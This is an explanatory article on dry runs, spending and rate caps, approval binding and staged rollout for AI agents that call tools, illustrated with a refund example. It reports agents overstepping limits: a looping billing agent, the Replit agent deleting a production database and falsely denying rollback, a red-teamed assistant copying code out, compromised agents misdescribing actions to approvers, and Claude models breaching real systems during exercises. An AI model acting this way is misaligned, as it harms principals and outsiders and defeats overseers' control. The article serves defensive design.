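# Dry runs, hard caps and staged go-live for AI agents that act automatically

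## What are dry runs, caps and staged go-live, and what do they protect against?

Dry runs, hard caps and staged go-live limit the damage an AI agent can do when it acts without a person approving each step. An agent here is an AI model that carries out a task over several steps by calling tools, such as a payment service or a database. During a dry run, the system reports what the agent would do without carrying it out. A hard cap is a limit on money or on the number of actions. Once the agent reaches it, software outside the model refuses the next action. Staged go-live moves an agent from dry run to full operation in steps, each with its own limits and its own test for moving on.

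Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report by Google's security consultancy, describes an example of the kind of loss at issue, which Churchill (2026) retells in detail in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*. A global financial-services company had given an agent direct read and write access to its internal billing databases to reconcile anomalies in its accounting ledger. The agent came upon a corrupted null value (a database's marker for missing data), and the tool it called to format the record failed. The agent kept attempting corrections in a loop instead of stopping or passing the record to a person, and each attempt triggered more paid calls. In under an hour, with no attacker involved, it made over 15,000 calls at a cost of about $50,000 and disrupted live business transactions.

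Each call cost about $3, so a reviewer would have found little to object to in any one of them, and a program that refused single calls above, say, $100 would have allowed them all. The loss came from the number of calls, more than four every second. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) makes the general point that a cap on each action does not limit the total. Reaching a large total through many actions that are each small enough to pass is called splitting.

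It is hard to say how many companies run such a risk. *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a survey of 3,600 decision-makers in which over half said their AI can act on its own. By contrast, *Companies Trust AI's Advice but Not Its Actions* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that every wholesale firm, 90% of retailers and 85% of construction firms only let agents look things up. The two results may well be compatible, since "can act on its own" could cover anything from sorting email to paying suppliers.

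### Tool calls and the enforcement point

A language model only produces text. For that text to move money, another program has to read it, recognise a request such as "refund $40 on this order", and call the payment service. The request is called a tool call, and the program that carries it out is called the orchestrator. The orchestrator returns the result to the model, the model produces its next request, and the cycle repeats until the task ends or something stops it. The agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for, which in the accounting case was the financial-services company.

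Every effect passes through the orchestrator, so that is an obvious place for a check. *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*, from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, argues for putting one there because nobody can predict or guarantee what the model will decide. Such a check, called an enforcement point, is code outside the model that every action must pass through and that can refuse it. AWS sells one as a gateway between the agent and its tools, with rules written in a language called Cedar. The gateway refuses anything that no rule permits. A sample rule in AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* lets a refund tool pay out only if a particular user makes the request and the amount is below $500. The documentation describes the limit as "$500 or less", but the gateway follows the code, so a refund of exactly $500 fails.

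The principal could instead write "never refund more than $500" into the prompt, the instructions that the model reads before it starts. But the model can lose track of this rule in a long task, or break it because of its own error or an attacker's planted instructions. A rule in code avoids this weakness as long as the code runs on every action, a condition that is easy to overlook. In *Bounded Loops*, a work on provable limits for agent software, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) checked their own work and six times found a limit that they had declared in a readable place but had not enforced anywhere.

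AWS warns that relying on human approval as the main control gives up the agent's autonomy and leads to approval fatigue, where people approve requests without checking them properly because there are so many. It accepts that human approval will always have a role in critical operations.

### What each measure bounds

A dry run postpones harm. The system stays in dry run until someone explicitly sets a live flag. Until then, the agent's mistakes have no consequences, and the principal can find and fix some of them. Any that remain take full effect once the system goes live. The protection also depends on what the dry run covers. If the accounting agent had only been able to propose ledger corrections, the live transactions would have been safe, but it would still have made paid calls, as Churchill acknowledges, so an agent that pays for each call needs a budget even in dry run.

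A hard cap limits how much harm an error can do, but doesn't make the error less likely. Churchill imagines a rate limit that stops the accounting agent at its 200th call. At about $3 a call, the loss would have been $600 or $700 instead of $50,000. Many companies have a spending dashboard or a billing alert, but neither is a cap. InfoQ (2026), discussing two other incidents with agents and cloud accounts, explains that an alert tied to the event fires when the agent acts, while budget-based controls work only when the invoice is drawn up. That is far too late for an agent that can spend $50,000 in an hour. Even a prompt alert only notifies someone, who must then get to a computer to stop the agent.

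Exposure is the most the principal can lose under the current limits before something stops the agent. Staged go-live keeps exposure low while the agent has little or no track record under real conditions. The principal starts it with few cases or low caps and raises them as the track record grows, up to a fixed ceiling that stays in place however well the agent performs. Whether this would have helped the financial-services company depends on how common corrupted records were in its ledger. If one record in a few hundred was corrupted, the loop would probably have started during a small early stage and caused little loss. If it was one in a million, the agent would most likely have passed every stage and had its full powers by the time it reached the bad record. The principal has to rely on the caps to limit losses from faults too rare to show up during the stages.

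The measures work best together, and *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a design for agents that manage computer infrastructure, combines them. A person who must approve a change sees a dry-run diff, which lists exactly what the change would alter. Each agent and each session has limits on tool calls, changes within a time window, and spending. In development, the agent may make ordinary changes by itself. In the test environment it must notify someone, and in production, where real customers depend on the system, it needs approval.

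Tighter containment reduces both the damage an agent can do and what it can accomplish, according to *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026). A refund agent with a $5 cap, for example, would be very safe and nearly useless. But containment can also let a principal stop watching each step, if the worst case is known. The paper points to Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, whose "full-auto" mode is acceptable only because the agent runs in a sandbox, a closed-off part of the computer that limits the damage.

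### Why agents go wrong, and why a cap works regardless

The most familiar cause is error. Models misread records, make up facts and write faulty code. According to the legal blog Inside Privacy, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that no combination of current methods eliminates such failures, and that agents' autonomy makes it harder for people to step in before harm occurs. If that is right, a principal has to plan for some errors getting through, however good the model is.

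Other people can also manipulate an agent. *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a test in which Mandiant's staff targeted a company's internal code-management assistant. They convinced it that it was part of an authorised security test and gave it an access token for an outside repository they controlled on GitHub, a site for storing code. GitHub was an approved destination, and the assistant copied sensitive internal code to the repository using only permissions it legitimately had.

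An agent may also pursue its task further than anyone wanted. Galletti (2026), in *AI agents don't have to fail in order to cause major problems*, warns banks that an agent can take an unexpected step towards its assigned goal that creates weaknesses which are hard to spot at the time, and that the problems can compound as the agent keeps acting. Alexis (2026), in *Why AI agents go rogue*, raises the same concern with finance chiefs, based on incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed.

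The accounting agent arguably belongs under two of these causes. A corrupted value and a failed tool set it off, which looks like error. But Churchill insists that the agent did what its builders had made it to do, which was to keep working at the task, and that the fault was that nobody had set a boundary. A cap works under either explanation, because the enforcement point only compares a number with a limit. It refuses the $3 call that would break the budget whether the cause is a bug, a fraudster or an agent pursuing its task for too long.

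This holds even when the company's own agent is not involved. Criminals steal companies' credentials for language models and run the models at the victims' expense. Sugue (2026), in *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills*, reports fraudulent charges that in some cases exceeded $100,000 in a single day, and Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) puts the cost to victims in the hundreds of thousands. A daily spending limit would stop the thief at the same amount as the looping agent. The model's provider would have to enforce it, though, because someone with stolen credentials can bypass the company's own enforcement point.

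A more serious limitation is that a cap only helps with harm that comes in countable amounts. In Mandiant's GitHub test, a spending limit would have done nothing, and a limit of one repository a day might still have let the most valuable one out. The company needed a narrower rule that allowed only its own GitHub account as a destination.

### Reversible and irreversible actions

Whether an action can be undone matters as well as its size. An action is reversible if the principal can restore the earlier state with an acceptable amount of time and money. For example, the principal can undo an edit to a file that has a saved copy, but can't restore a database deleted without a backup or recall an email that a customer has read. A good log and a prompt alert may be enough for reversible actions, because the principal can fix mistakes later. Any check on an irreversible action has to happen before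 the agent acts.

Irreversible actions appear to be a small share of what agents do. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed close to a million tool calls made by its customers' agents and classed only 0.8% as irreversible. It found that 80% of the calls came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, and that 73% seemed to have a human involved in some way. These figures deserve some caution because Anthropic's own model, Claude, classified each call separately, without seeing how the calls fitted together into longer tasks. Software engineering also made up nearly half the sample, and programmers can usually restore an earlier version of their work. Finance and customer service, where an action often reaches an outsider at once, accounted for only a few percentage points each. The 0.8% figure doesn't measure how much of the harm comes from irreversible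 actions. At that rate, an agent that makes 1,000 calls a day would take eight irreversible actions daily.

Designers of limits tend to treat these actions separately. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* describes a system that requires a person's approval for deletions even in development and refuses them in production. *Insuring Every Action* (2026) proposes a gate that counts each action against a risk budget. If too little of the budget remains for an ordinary change, the gate produces a dry-run diff instead of making the change. In one version, a refused action goes to a person if it is destructive, involves a large sum or commits the principal to an outside party.

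### An example: the refund agent

The following example is invented, and its figures stay the same throughout. An online retailer, the principal, uses an agent to handle refund requests. The agent handles an average of 200 refunds a day. The amounts follow an exponential distribution with a mean of $50, so the chance that a refund exceeds x dollars is e^(−x/50). Nearly two-thirds of refunds are below $50, and only about 0.7% are above $250, or about one a day. The agent pays out about $10,000 on an average day.

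The retailer has placed an enforcement point between the agent and the payment service, with three hard caps:

| Limit | Kind | What the enforcement point refuses |
|---|---|---|
| $250 per refund | per-action cap | any single refund above $250 |
| 40 refunds an hour | rate limit | any further refund in an hour that has already had 40 |
| $12,000 a day | cumulative cap | any refund that would take the day's total above $12,000 |

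The enforcement point needs only the current request to apply the per-action cap, so this check is stateless. The hourly and daily limits need stateful checks, which keep a running count or total of what has already gone out.

A mistaken refund can only sometimes be reversed. The retailer can ask the customer to return the money, and some will, but it cannot rely on this, least of all when the customer set out to get money they were not owed. In the example, money wrongly paid out counts as lost.

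## How does a dry run work, and why make it the default?

A dry run follows the same path as a real action but stops before the last step. Suppose the refund agent decides that a customer should get $40 back. It makes a tool call with the order number and the amount. The enforcement point checks that the order exists, that the customer paid at least $40 for it, and that the refund breaks none of the three caps. It then works out that $40 would go from the retailer's account to that customer's card, and writes this into a preview that a person can read. Only a live run then sends the request to the payment service.

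The live flag decides which of these happens. The safest code treats every value except one as a dry run:

```
function handle(action):
    if not valid(action) or breaks_a_cap(action):
        return "refused"
    effect = compute_effect(action)    # may look things up but changes nothing
    write_preview(effect)
    if read_live_flag() == "live":     # only this exact word
        return carry_out(effect)
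    return "dry run: nothing was done"
```

function read_live_flag():
    try:
        return the setting, from a store the agent cannot write to
    on any error:
        return nothing
```

If someone forgets the flag or misspells it, or the settings file fails to load, the agent stays in dry run. A retailer who types "Live" with a capital letter will see that no refunds have gone out and can fix the typo. If the code went live unless it found the exact words "dry run", the same kind of typo could cost up to $12,000 a day.

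Widely used tools differ on this point. According to its documentation, Kubernetes, a system that runs applications across many servers, changes nothing when given `dryRun=All` but makes the change when given `dryRun` with no value. An engineer who leaves the safe option unfinished therefore gets a live run. PowerShell, Microsoft's command language, is stricter. Wilson (2011), in *Make a Simple Change to PowerShell to Prevent Accidents*, turned on a preference that makes every supporting command preview its effect by default. To make a real change, he had to add `-whatif:$false` to each command, because the override did not carry over to the next one. When he left out the dollar sign, PowerShell returned an error and did nothing.

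### Previews from the caller and from the system that acts

A preview can come from the program that makes the request or from the system that would carry it out. Kubernetes' command-line tool, kubectl, offers both. With the "client" option, it prints the request without sending it. Layadi, a forum user asking about the two options, points out that this cannot validate the request, because it never reaches the server. With the "server" option, kubectl sends the request marked as a dry run. The server then checks it against the cluster's rules, fills in default values, merges the change with what is already there, and skips only the final save. Kubernetes' *APIServer dry-run and kubectl diff* (2019) explains that the user gets back either the object as the server would have applied it or the error that would have stopped the request.

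For the refund agent, the difference could be a second payment to the same customer. If a human colleague had already refunded order 88214 by phone, the payment service might have the only record. The agent's own preview would still read "refund $40 on order 88214" and look fine. In that case, only a preview from the payment service would show the error.

But the system that carries out the actions must make sure that a preview has no side effects. A Kubernetes cluster can call outside programs to check each request, and some of those programs make changes of their own, such as writing to another database. Kubernetes rejects a dry-run request that would trigger such a program, unless its developer has declared that it has no side effects in a dry run. The payment service in the example would need a similar rule so that a preview doesn't email the customer that a refund is on its way.

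PowerShell leaves the preview to each command. In *Everything you wanted to know about ShouldProcess*, Marquette shows a command that deletes everything in a folder. With the `-WhatIf` option, it lists the three files it would remove, including one called importantfile.txt. Marquette advises programmers to put the check immediately around the line that makes the change, so that the preview still runs all the preparation and validation and shows the user any errors there. But every command has to receive the setting, and PowerShell doesn't pass it on when a function in one script module calls a function in another. The user then asks for a preview and part of the work happens for real. Marquette calls this "very dangerous" because each module works correctly when tested alone.

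An agent with a dozen tools runs the same risk if each tool has to check the flag itself. A single enforcement point in front of all the tools avoids this. It has less information about payments than the payment service does, so it should probably request the service's own preview where one exists and send nothing where none does. Even a server's preview doesn't check everything. For example, the dry run in Knative, an add-on for Kubernetes, contacts no external systems, according to the project.

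### Dry-run modes in agent products

GitHub Agentic Workflows runs an AI agent in a code repository whenever a chosen event occurs, such as a user reporting a bug. GitHub's *Staged Mode* describes a dry run in which the agent does its full analysis, but GitHub skips every write and produces a preview instead. The preview shows the complete text, labels and assignees of each item, with a count at the end. The principal can also stage one kind of output and leave others live, for example by previewing proposed code changes while letting the agent post comments.

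Staged mode is off unless the principal adds a line to turn it on. Developers who add their own kinds of output must also write their own previews. GitHub's sample code for this sends a real Slack message unless a variable is exactly "true". It therefore sends the message when the variable is missing, which is the reverse of the pseudocode above.

Azure SRE Agent, from Microsoft's cloud business, diagnoses and repairs faults in running systems. According to Microsoft's *Run Modes*, an agent in review mode proposes an action and waits for someone to press "Approve" or "Deny". If it proposes restarting a slow application, for example, it warns that this may cause 30 to 60 seconds of downtime. The approval is in effect a live flag for that one action. In autonomous mode, the agent acts at once and reports afterwards.

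Review mode covers only commands to Azure's infrastructure. The agent can still send emails and post to Teams, Microsoft's chat service, without approval unless the principal adds separate rules for those tools. This boundary is odd, since a restart causes a minute of downtime and nobody can recall an email. New agents start in review mode, but incident response plans and scheduled tasks start in autonomous mode, even though Microsoft recommends review for incidents in production. A principal who accepts every default could easily believe that the agent will ask before acting.

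### Who should hold the live flag

The principal, or a named person who acts for it, should control the flag. At the retailer, that would be whoever is responsible for the refund budget. The agent must not be able to set the flag. A dry run is meant to catch an agent that is mistaken, manipulated or too persistent, and any of those faults could also lead the agent to switch itself to live.

Hiding the dry-run setting from the agent isn't enough if the agent's credentials also allow real changes. Kubernetes requires the same permission for a dry run as for the real change, so an agent with that permission can make the change by leaving out the dry-run parameter. The retailer should therefore give the payment credentials only to the enforcement point. With Terraform, a tool from the company HashiCorp that sets up cloud systems from a written description, the dry run can use more limited credentials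 than the real change. Terraform first produces a plan of the changes and then applies it, and HashiCorp's *Running Terraform in automation* mentions creating the plan with read-only credentials. An agent with those credentials could propose any change but couldn't make it.

The approval must also come from somewhere the agent and its correspondents can't reach. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) recounts a case from an earlier red-team study, in which researchers attacked agents to find their weaknesses. An agent asked twice for confirmation before a destructive reset. Both times, the person who had requested the reset answered, and that person was not the owner.

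Microsoft lets only the agent's administrators approve actions in review mode. An ordinary user who creates a scheduled task through the programming interface can't give it more freedom than the agent's general setting allows. But the check happens only when the user creates the task, so if an administrator later tightens the general setting, existing autonomous tasks apparently stay autonomous. The retailer could reasonably let any employee turn the flag off, since that needs much less control than turning it on.

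### What a useful preview contains

A reviewer needs to see who or what the actions would affect, how many there are, what they add up to, and which of them nobody could undo. For a batch of refunds, the enforcement point might write:

```
DRY RUN: no money has moved
Proposed:          24 refunds to 22 customers, total $1,187.50
Largest:           $231.00 to customer 5120, order 88214
More than one:     customers 5120 and 6034, two refunds each
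Would be refused:  one further refund of $310.00 (cap: $250)
Proposed today:    $6,402.00 of $12,000, including this batch
Cannot be undone:  all 24
```

The individual refunds belong underneath the day's summary line, so that reviewers can check them. Given only a list of 24 refunds, like the one PowerShell prints for files, few reviewers would add up the total or notice that two customers appear twice. To produce the summary line, the enforcement point has to keep a running total of proposed refunds, separate from the total of real ones.

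A dry run should compute every line of its summary from the tool calls themselves. If the agent writes the summary, an agent that has misread an order will describe the refund it meant to make, and an agent under an attacker's control will describe whatever is likely to be approved. In an example from Kodathala and colleagues, a user asks for a report to be emailed to their boss, and the compromised agent adds a blind copy to an address of its own. The researchers asked 15 language models to approve or refuse the request. All 15 approved it when they saw only the agent's description, but refused it when they saw a card that trusted code had generated from the call, with both recipients in the title.

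The researchers' card also shows blank and invisible characters, which an attacker can use to push part of a command off the screen. It flags new recipients and puts the agent's explanation in a box marked as untrusted.

### Binding the approval to the action

A preview doesn't protect users if the agent can do something else after they approve it. Terraform handles this with a saved plan, which the user writes to a file, inspects, and passes to the command that applies it. HashiCorp's *terraform apply command* explains that Terraform treats passing the file as approval, so it performs the operations in that file without asking again. The command fails if a script runs it with prompts turned off and supplies neither a plan nor an explicit option to skip approval.

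HashiCorp recommends keeping only one plan waiting at a time, so that nobody approves one and applies another. Applying a plan invalidates any others made from the same starting state. HashiCorp's hosted service also has a type of plan that users can review but not apply. When they go ahead with the changes, Terraform recalculates them, and if the systems have changed since the review, it may make changes that nobody has reviewed.

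For agents, Kodathala and colleagues argue that an approval is only worth something if a compromised agent cannot produce it and if it commits to exactly the action that runs. They borrow part of this from European payment rules, under which the code that a customer enters must be tied to the amount and the payee. Their reference design, called ASU, works as follows:

1. The agent sends its tool call to a gateway on a separate computer.
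2. The gateway rewrites the call in a standard form, with the tool, every argument and every recipient. From this record it computes a digest, a short code that changes if any detail changes.
3. The gateway shows the user a card on their phone, drawn up from the same record.
4. If the user approves, the phone signs a message containing the digest with a passkey, a secret key that the agent has no access to.
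5. The gateway carries out its own stored copy of the call, once. If the agent sends the call again with different arguments, the digests don't match and the gateway refuses.

Suppose a supervisor at the retailer approves a $40 refund, and the agent then tries to use that approval to refund $240 to another card. If the approval covers the agent's whole session, the refund goes through because it is still below the $250 cap, but under ASU it fails. In the researchers' scripted tests, changing the arguments after approval and reusing an old approval both worked every time against session-wide approvals and never against ASU.

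Binding doesn't help if the approver agreed to the wrong thing. The researchers tested this with an agent that described the user's real request while asking for an attacker's action. The attack succeeded 54% of the time when the approver saw the agent's description and 3% when it saw the trusted card. The approver was a program that compared the card exactly with the task, which the researchers say is better than any person. Language models make a more realistic test, since some products already use them as approvers. Across 23 attacks, the 15 models tested caught 30% from the agent's description and 98% from the card. With the card, they also refused 16% of harmless requests, up from none with the agent's description. Most of these refusals were over dummy text that the researchers used in place of real messages, and without those refusals the rate would have been about 2%.

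The researchers also report several things that did not work:

- **The phone** made no measurable difference. A trusted card on the agent's own computer did equally well, although no experiment gave the attacker control of that computer's display, which is the case where a second device should matter most.
- **Limits on the number of requests** did not stop an agent that kept asking until someone said yes. It still succeeded 45% to 60% of the time against a simulated human approver.
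- **The card** gave no protection when the simulated approver believed the agent's explanation whenever it was visible. The attack then succeeded 54% of the time, as before. Removing the explanation cut this to 5%.
- **An "allow similar" button** made careless approval more costly, because one careless click also approved later actions. The success rate of one attack rose from 30% to 70%.

An approval step can't stop an action that the rules allow without approval. The tests involved no real people, so they don't measure how often a tired supervisor would catch a bad refund.

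Existing agent software often doesn't even bind an approval to the exact action that was approved. Kodathala and colleagues could measure this binding in eight approval mechanisms. It held up in three and partly in one, while the other four let someone change the action after approval. In five of the frameworks they tested, an approved action ran twice if someone rolled the agent back to an earlier state and resumed it, which for the retailer would mean paying the same refund twice.

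### The Replit deletion

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an app on Replit, where an AI agent writes code from users' descriptions. According to SaaStr, the agent deleted a production database with 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 company profiles. Lemkin had declared a freeze on all changes and repeated his instructions eleven times in capital letters. SFist (2025) reports that the agent also had instructions to show proposed changes before making them.

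So the agent had been told to do a dry run, but the instruction was only text for the model to read, and nothing enforced it. Development and production shared a single database, which SaaStr says it had never imagined, and the agent had direct access to it. If the deletion had needed to pass through an enforcement point in dry-run mode, Lemkin would have seen a preview listing more than a thousand records, and nothing would have been deleted.

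The agent then falsely told Lemkin that a rollback would not work, and he later recovered the data himself (Fortune, 2025). The Stack called the affair "a social media storm in a vibe-coded teacup" and criticised Lemkin for believing the agent. Even so, the recovery depended on the user happening to doubt the agent, which is a weak safeguard.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote on X on 20 July that the deletion was "unacceptable and should never be possible". He said Replit had started to separate development databases from production ones automatically and was working on a mode in which the agent could only plan and chat. He also pointed to backups that restore a project with one click. According to NDTV, he offered Lemkin a refund and promised an investigation. Replit (2025) announced the planning mode on 5 September.

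Separating the databases matters more than the planning mode because it works even when the user forgets to ask for it. Replit's *Production databases* now states that the agent cannot modify the production database and reads from a read-only copy. The agent's changes to the structure of the development database reach production only when the user publishes the app. Replit then flags changes that could remove data, lets the user test the app on a converted copy, and waits for approval. This is similar to Terraform's plan and apply.

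The user can still approve a harmful change. For example, if the agent has renamed a column and the user doesn't confirm that it is a rename, publishing drops the column's data. SaaStr welcomed the planning mode as a way to keep talking to the agent during a freeze, but didn't think it would truly enforce one.

### The case against dry run as the default

Waiting for approval takes staff time and delays the agent's actions. If a supervisor at the retailer spent 30 seconds on each of the 200 refunds a day, the reviews would take 100 minutes, and customers would wait longer for their money. For some agents, delay defeats the purpose. If an agent finds a crashed service at three in the morning and only proposes a restart, the service stays down until someone wakes up, which may be why Microsoft starts incident plans in autonomous mode. If someone forgets to set the live flag, the agent can also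 appear to be working for a while before anyone notices that it is taking no action.

People may also stop reading the previews. Wilson recommended PowerShell's preview-by-default setting for important servers, but admitted that he had not turned it on for any of his own systems. Kodathala and colleagues simulated an approver who grows more careless with every request. Attacks succeeded in 35% of sessions when the system prompted the approver about everything, 31% when it prompted only about amounts and new payees, and 62% when it never did. The researchers chose the fatigue rate themselves, and the policies' ranking depends on it, so the gap between 35% and 31% means little.

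Most of the complaint about delay is about staying in dry run too long. The default applies only when nobody has chosen a mode. The retailer can read previews for a while and then set the flag to live for refunds within the caps. Microsoft suggests watching an agent's proposals for two to four weeks and then going live with the kinds that the reviewer always approves. The owner of the crashed service can decide in advance that restarts are live and deletions are not. If someone forgets to change the flag, a daily message that the agent is still in dry run would reveal the mistake by the next morning.

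The objection that reviewers won't read the previews is harder to answer. A summary helps because a supervisor can check the seven lines above in about a minute, but may click quickly through 24 separate requests. Some reviewers will still approve the summary without reading it, and then only the caps protect the retailer.

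## When does a dry run give false assurance?

A clean preview is reassuring only if the live run would go the same way. The preview must include everything the action does, and nothing relevant can change before the action runs. In a task with several steps, the agent must also get the replies it would get live. Finally, the system must actually be in dry run, which is not guaranteed.

### Effects missing from the preview

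Suppose every refund also makes the retailer's shipping software buy a $6 return label and email it to the customer. The payment service has no record of labels, so its preview of the 24 refunds would still total $1,187.50. The live batch would cost $144 more and send 24 emails that no reviewer had seen.

It would be worse if the software bought the label earlier, when the agent looked up how much the customer was owed. The dry run would then spend about $1,200 a day on labels for 200 refunds, under a heading that reads "no money has moved". A developer sorting the agent's tools into those that read and those that write could easily mistake one called `get_refund_quote` for a tool that only reads.

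A dry run can also leave untested the permissions that the live run needs. Read-only credentials make a Terraform plan safe, but planning with them doesn't show whether the live credentials allow every change. An approved batch may therefore stop after making only some of its changes.

A dry run can give false assurance even when the simulation is good, if the check uses the wrong number from it. Ghosh (2026), in *Proof-Gated Signing*, describes a guard for agents that control cryptocurrency wallets. The guard simulates each transaction and refuses it if the wallet would lose too much value, but it doesn't count payments to approved payees as losses. The first draft excluded the full amount that the agent meant to pay. Some tokens (currencies issued on a blockchain) charge a fee on each transfer, which goes to someone the token's owner chooses. An attacker who owned such a token could therefore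 take part of a payment without the guard counting it as a loss. An independent audit found the flaw, and the guard now excludes only the amount the payee receives if that is smaller.

Some effects never reach the simulation. For example, a wallet can sign, outside the blockchain, a permission that lets someone take money later. Ghosh says such signatures need a separate check. The guard also rejects transactions involving tokens it can't price, which blocks some legitimate ones. For the retailer, an easier first step would be to have the preview list the effects it leaves out, such as labels and emails, so the supervisor at least knows to ask about them.

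### Changes between the preview and the action

Suppose a supervisor approves the $40 refund on order 88214 at nine in the morning, and the batch runs at noon. At eleven, a colleague refunds the same order by phone. The preview was correct at nine but is out of date by noon, so the customer gets $80 instead of $40. Binding the approval to the action doesn't prevent this, because the agent does exactly what the supervisor approved.

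Ghosh calls this state drift and points out that an attacker can cause it on purpose. In one of the tests, the attacker sets a token's transfer fee to zero, waits for the guard to check a payment, and raises the fee to between 30% and 90% before the payment goes through. The design deals with this by checking again at the moment of execution:

1. The guard, which alone holds the signing key, runs the proposed transaction on a local copy of the blockchain and records its effects on the wallet.
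2. A solver, a program that searches for counterexamples, checks those effects against the owner's policy at every price within 0.5% of the quoted one. In the tests, a transaction could lose at most 3% of the value sent plus $25, so a $10,000 trade could lose $325. There was also a $5,000 limit on losses per session.
3. The guard turns the simulated effects into conditions. The wallet may not send more than in the simulation, it must receive at least 99% of what the simulation showed, and each payee must receive the credited amount. The solver then proves that any outcome meeting these conditions also satisfies the policy.
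4. The wallet runs the transaction and checks the conditions in one indivisible step. If any condition fails, the whole transaction is undone.

Ghosh tested this on 260 scripted scenarios, 140 of them harmful. In 50 of the harmful scenarios, an attacker changed something between the check and the execution. The comparison included an allowlist, which permits only named contracts and recipients, and the same guard without the final conditions.

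| Defence | Harmful scenarios prevented | Drift scenarios prevented | Honest scenarios passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allowlist | 71.4% | 10 of 50 | 83.3% |
| Simulation and policy check only | 57.9% | 0 of 50 | 97.5% |
| Full design | 93.6% | 50 of 50 | 97.5% |

The full design undid the transaction in 40 of the 50 drift scenarios. In the other ten, the attacker could read the conditions in advance but found no profitable attack that met them. Without a guard, the same attacker took between $13,300 and $32,300 each time. All nine harmful scenarios that got past the full design used splitting, draining funds slowly through small losses.

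A preview can even make a reviewer less careful. Ghosh asked a Claude model to approve or refuse transactions in a smaller set of scenarios, with and without the simulated effects. It prevented 58.3% of attacks either way. With the simulation, it caught a fake exchange five times out of five instead of once. But in another attack, the owner of an exchange replaced its code after the check. The model approved two of the five transactions when it saw only the calls, and all five when it also saw the clean simulation. Five cases are very few, but the simulation plausibly reassured the model because it accurately showed what the code did before it was replaced.

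Ghosh designed both the defence and the tests, and didn't measure how often real transactions drift, so the percentages are weak evidence of how much money the method would save in practice. Rechecking also blocks some ordinary transactions. In sessions of ordinary trading, 183 of 200 transactions passed when market prices stayed close to the guard's own, but only 155 passed when they diverged.

The retailer can't copy the last step of the design, because it can't undo a refund once the money has reached a card. It has to check before paying that nobody has refunded any of order 88214 yet, and only then refund the $40. Ideally, the payment service would check this and pay in a single step, so that the colleague's refund couldn't happen between the two. If the service doesn't offer that, the enforcement point can look up the order just before it sends the refund, which leaves a gap of perhaps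 a second instead of three hours.

Whether the guard catches an attack also depends on which conditions it checks. In the transfer-fee attack, the wallet's balance changed exactly as the simulation had predicted. Only the check on what the payee received caught the theft, and a version of the guard without that check let all ten such attacks through.

### Steps that depend on invented results

When a dry run holds back a refund, something else has to supply the payment service's reply, and the agent chooses its next step based on that reply.

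Suppose a customer returns a $90 item from a $200 order. Live, the refund agent would request a $90 refund, check the order to confirm it, and then email the customer. In the dry run, the enforcement point replies "completed" although no money has moved. The agent finds no refund on the order, treats the request as failed, and requests another $90. The preview now shows $180 in refunds, and the supervisor spends the afternoon looking for a bug that wouldn't occur live.

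So the developers make the lookup agree with the invented reply. The next dry run shows one refund and one email, and the supervisor switches the agent to live. But the real payment service sometimes replies "pending", and the order then shows no refund until the next day. The agent requests the refund again, and this time the customer actually receives $180 in total. The enforcement point allows both refunds because each is below the $250 cap and together they are below the $200 the customer paid. The dry run couldn't have revealed the problem because nobody had thought to include "pending" among the invented replies.

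A truthful reply also has drawbacks. If the enforcement point returns "dry run: nothing was done", as in the earlier pseudocode, the agent may stop there or try to compensate the customer another way, such as with store credit. Either way, the supervisor learns little about the live run.

The problem grows with the number of changes. Suppose each invented reply matches the live one 97% of the time, independently of the others. A preview of a task with one real change then follows the live path 97% of the time, but with 20 changes it does so only about 54% of the time (0.97^20). The refund agent makes only one or two changes per case, so its previews should mostly be right. For an agent that reorganises a database, the later part of a preview may be close to a guess.

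Anthropic had the same difficulty when it studied agents by replaying parts of their past runs with another Claude model simulating the tools' replies. It warned that the simulated replies could not perfectly reproduce the original environment and might make the agents' behaviour unrepresentative.

Ghosh's guard avoids inventing results by running a whole batch of calls on the copy of the blockchain, so a second trade uses the proceeds of the first. But the agent has to choose the whole batch in advance, so it can't base its second call on the result of the first. The retailer would need a test version of the payment service that keeps its own records, so that a refund in step one shows up in the lookup in step two. The developers should also make the test version simulate problems, such as a "pending" or "card closed" reply, or no reply at all. If that is too much work, the preview can stop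 at the first real change in each case and label everything after it as uncertain.

### Confusion about which mode is on

Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during exercises that its staff believed were cut off from the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the first three, which happened during capture-the-flag exercises, where a model has to break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of information. Anthropic told the models in the prompt that they were in a simulation without internet access. But the machines were connected to the open internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside company that ran the exercises. The prompt also set no limits on where the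 models could search.

Neither company knew until July, when Anthropic reviewed 141,006 past runs after OpenAI disclosed an escape by its own models. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by then hadn't noticed anything. The fourth incident, which Anthropic missed in its first search, dated from January. In the case Anthropic initially described as the most serious, Claude Opus 4.7 got into a database with several hundred rows of a real company's data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, a public site for Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it.

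The models had plenty of evidence that the systems were real, and they handled it differently:

- **Claude Mythos 5** noted at one point that a website's defences smelled "like the REAL internet". In its next step it reasoned that publishing its package on the real site would be wrong, but decided that it was probably in a simulation after all. It took the date, 2026, as a sign that the setting was staged, and later treated the outside systems that installed its package as actors in the exercise.
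- **Claude Opus 4.7** recognised that its target was a real company. It assumed that the company was part of the exercise, because it could reach the company's systems and the name matched the fictional target's.
- **An internal research model** ran tests to find out whether the internet was real and concluded that it was on a complete replica. It stopped much later, when it recognised a real company. In replays from that point, it backed down within ten actions only 5.5% of the time, so the retreat may have been lucky.

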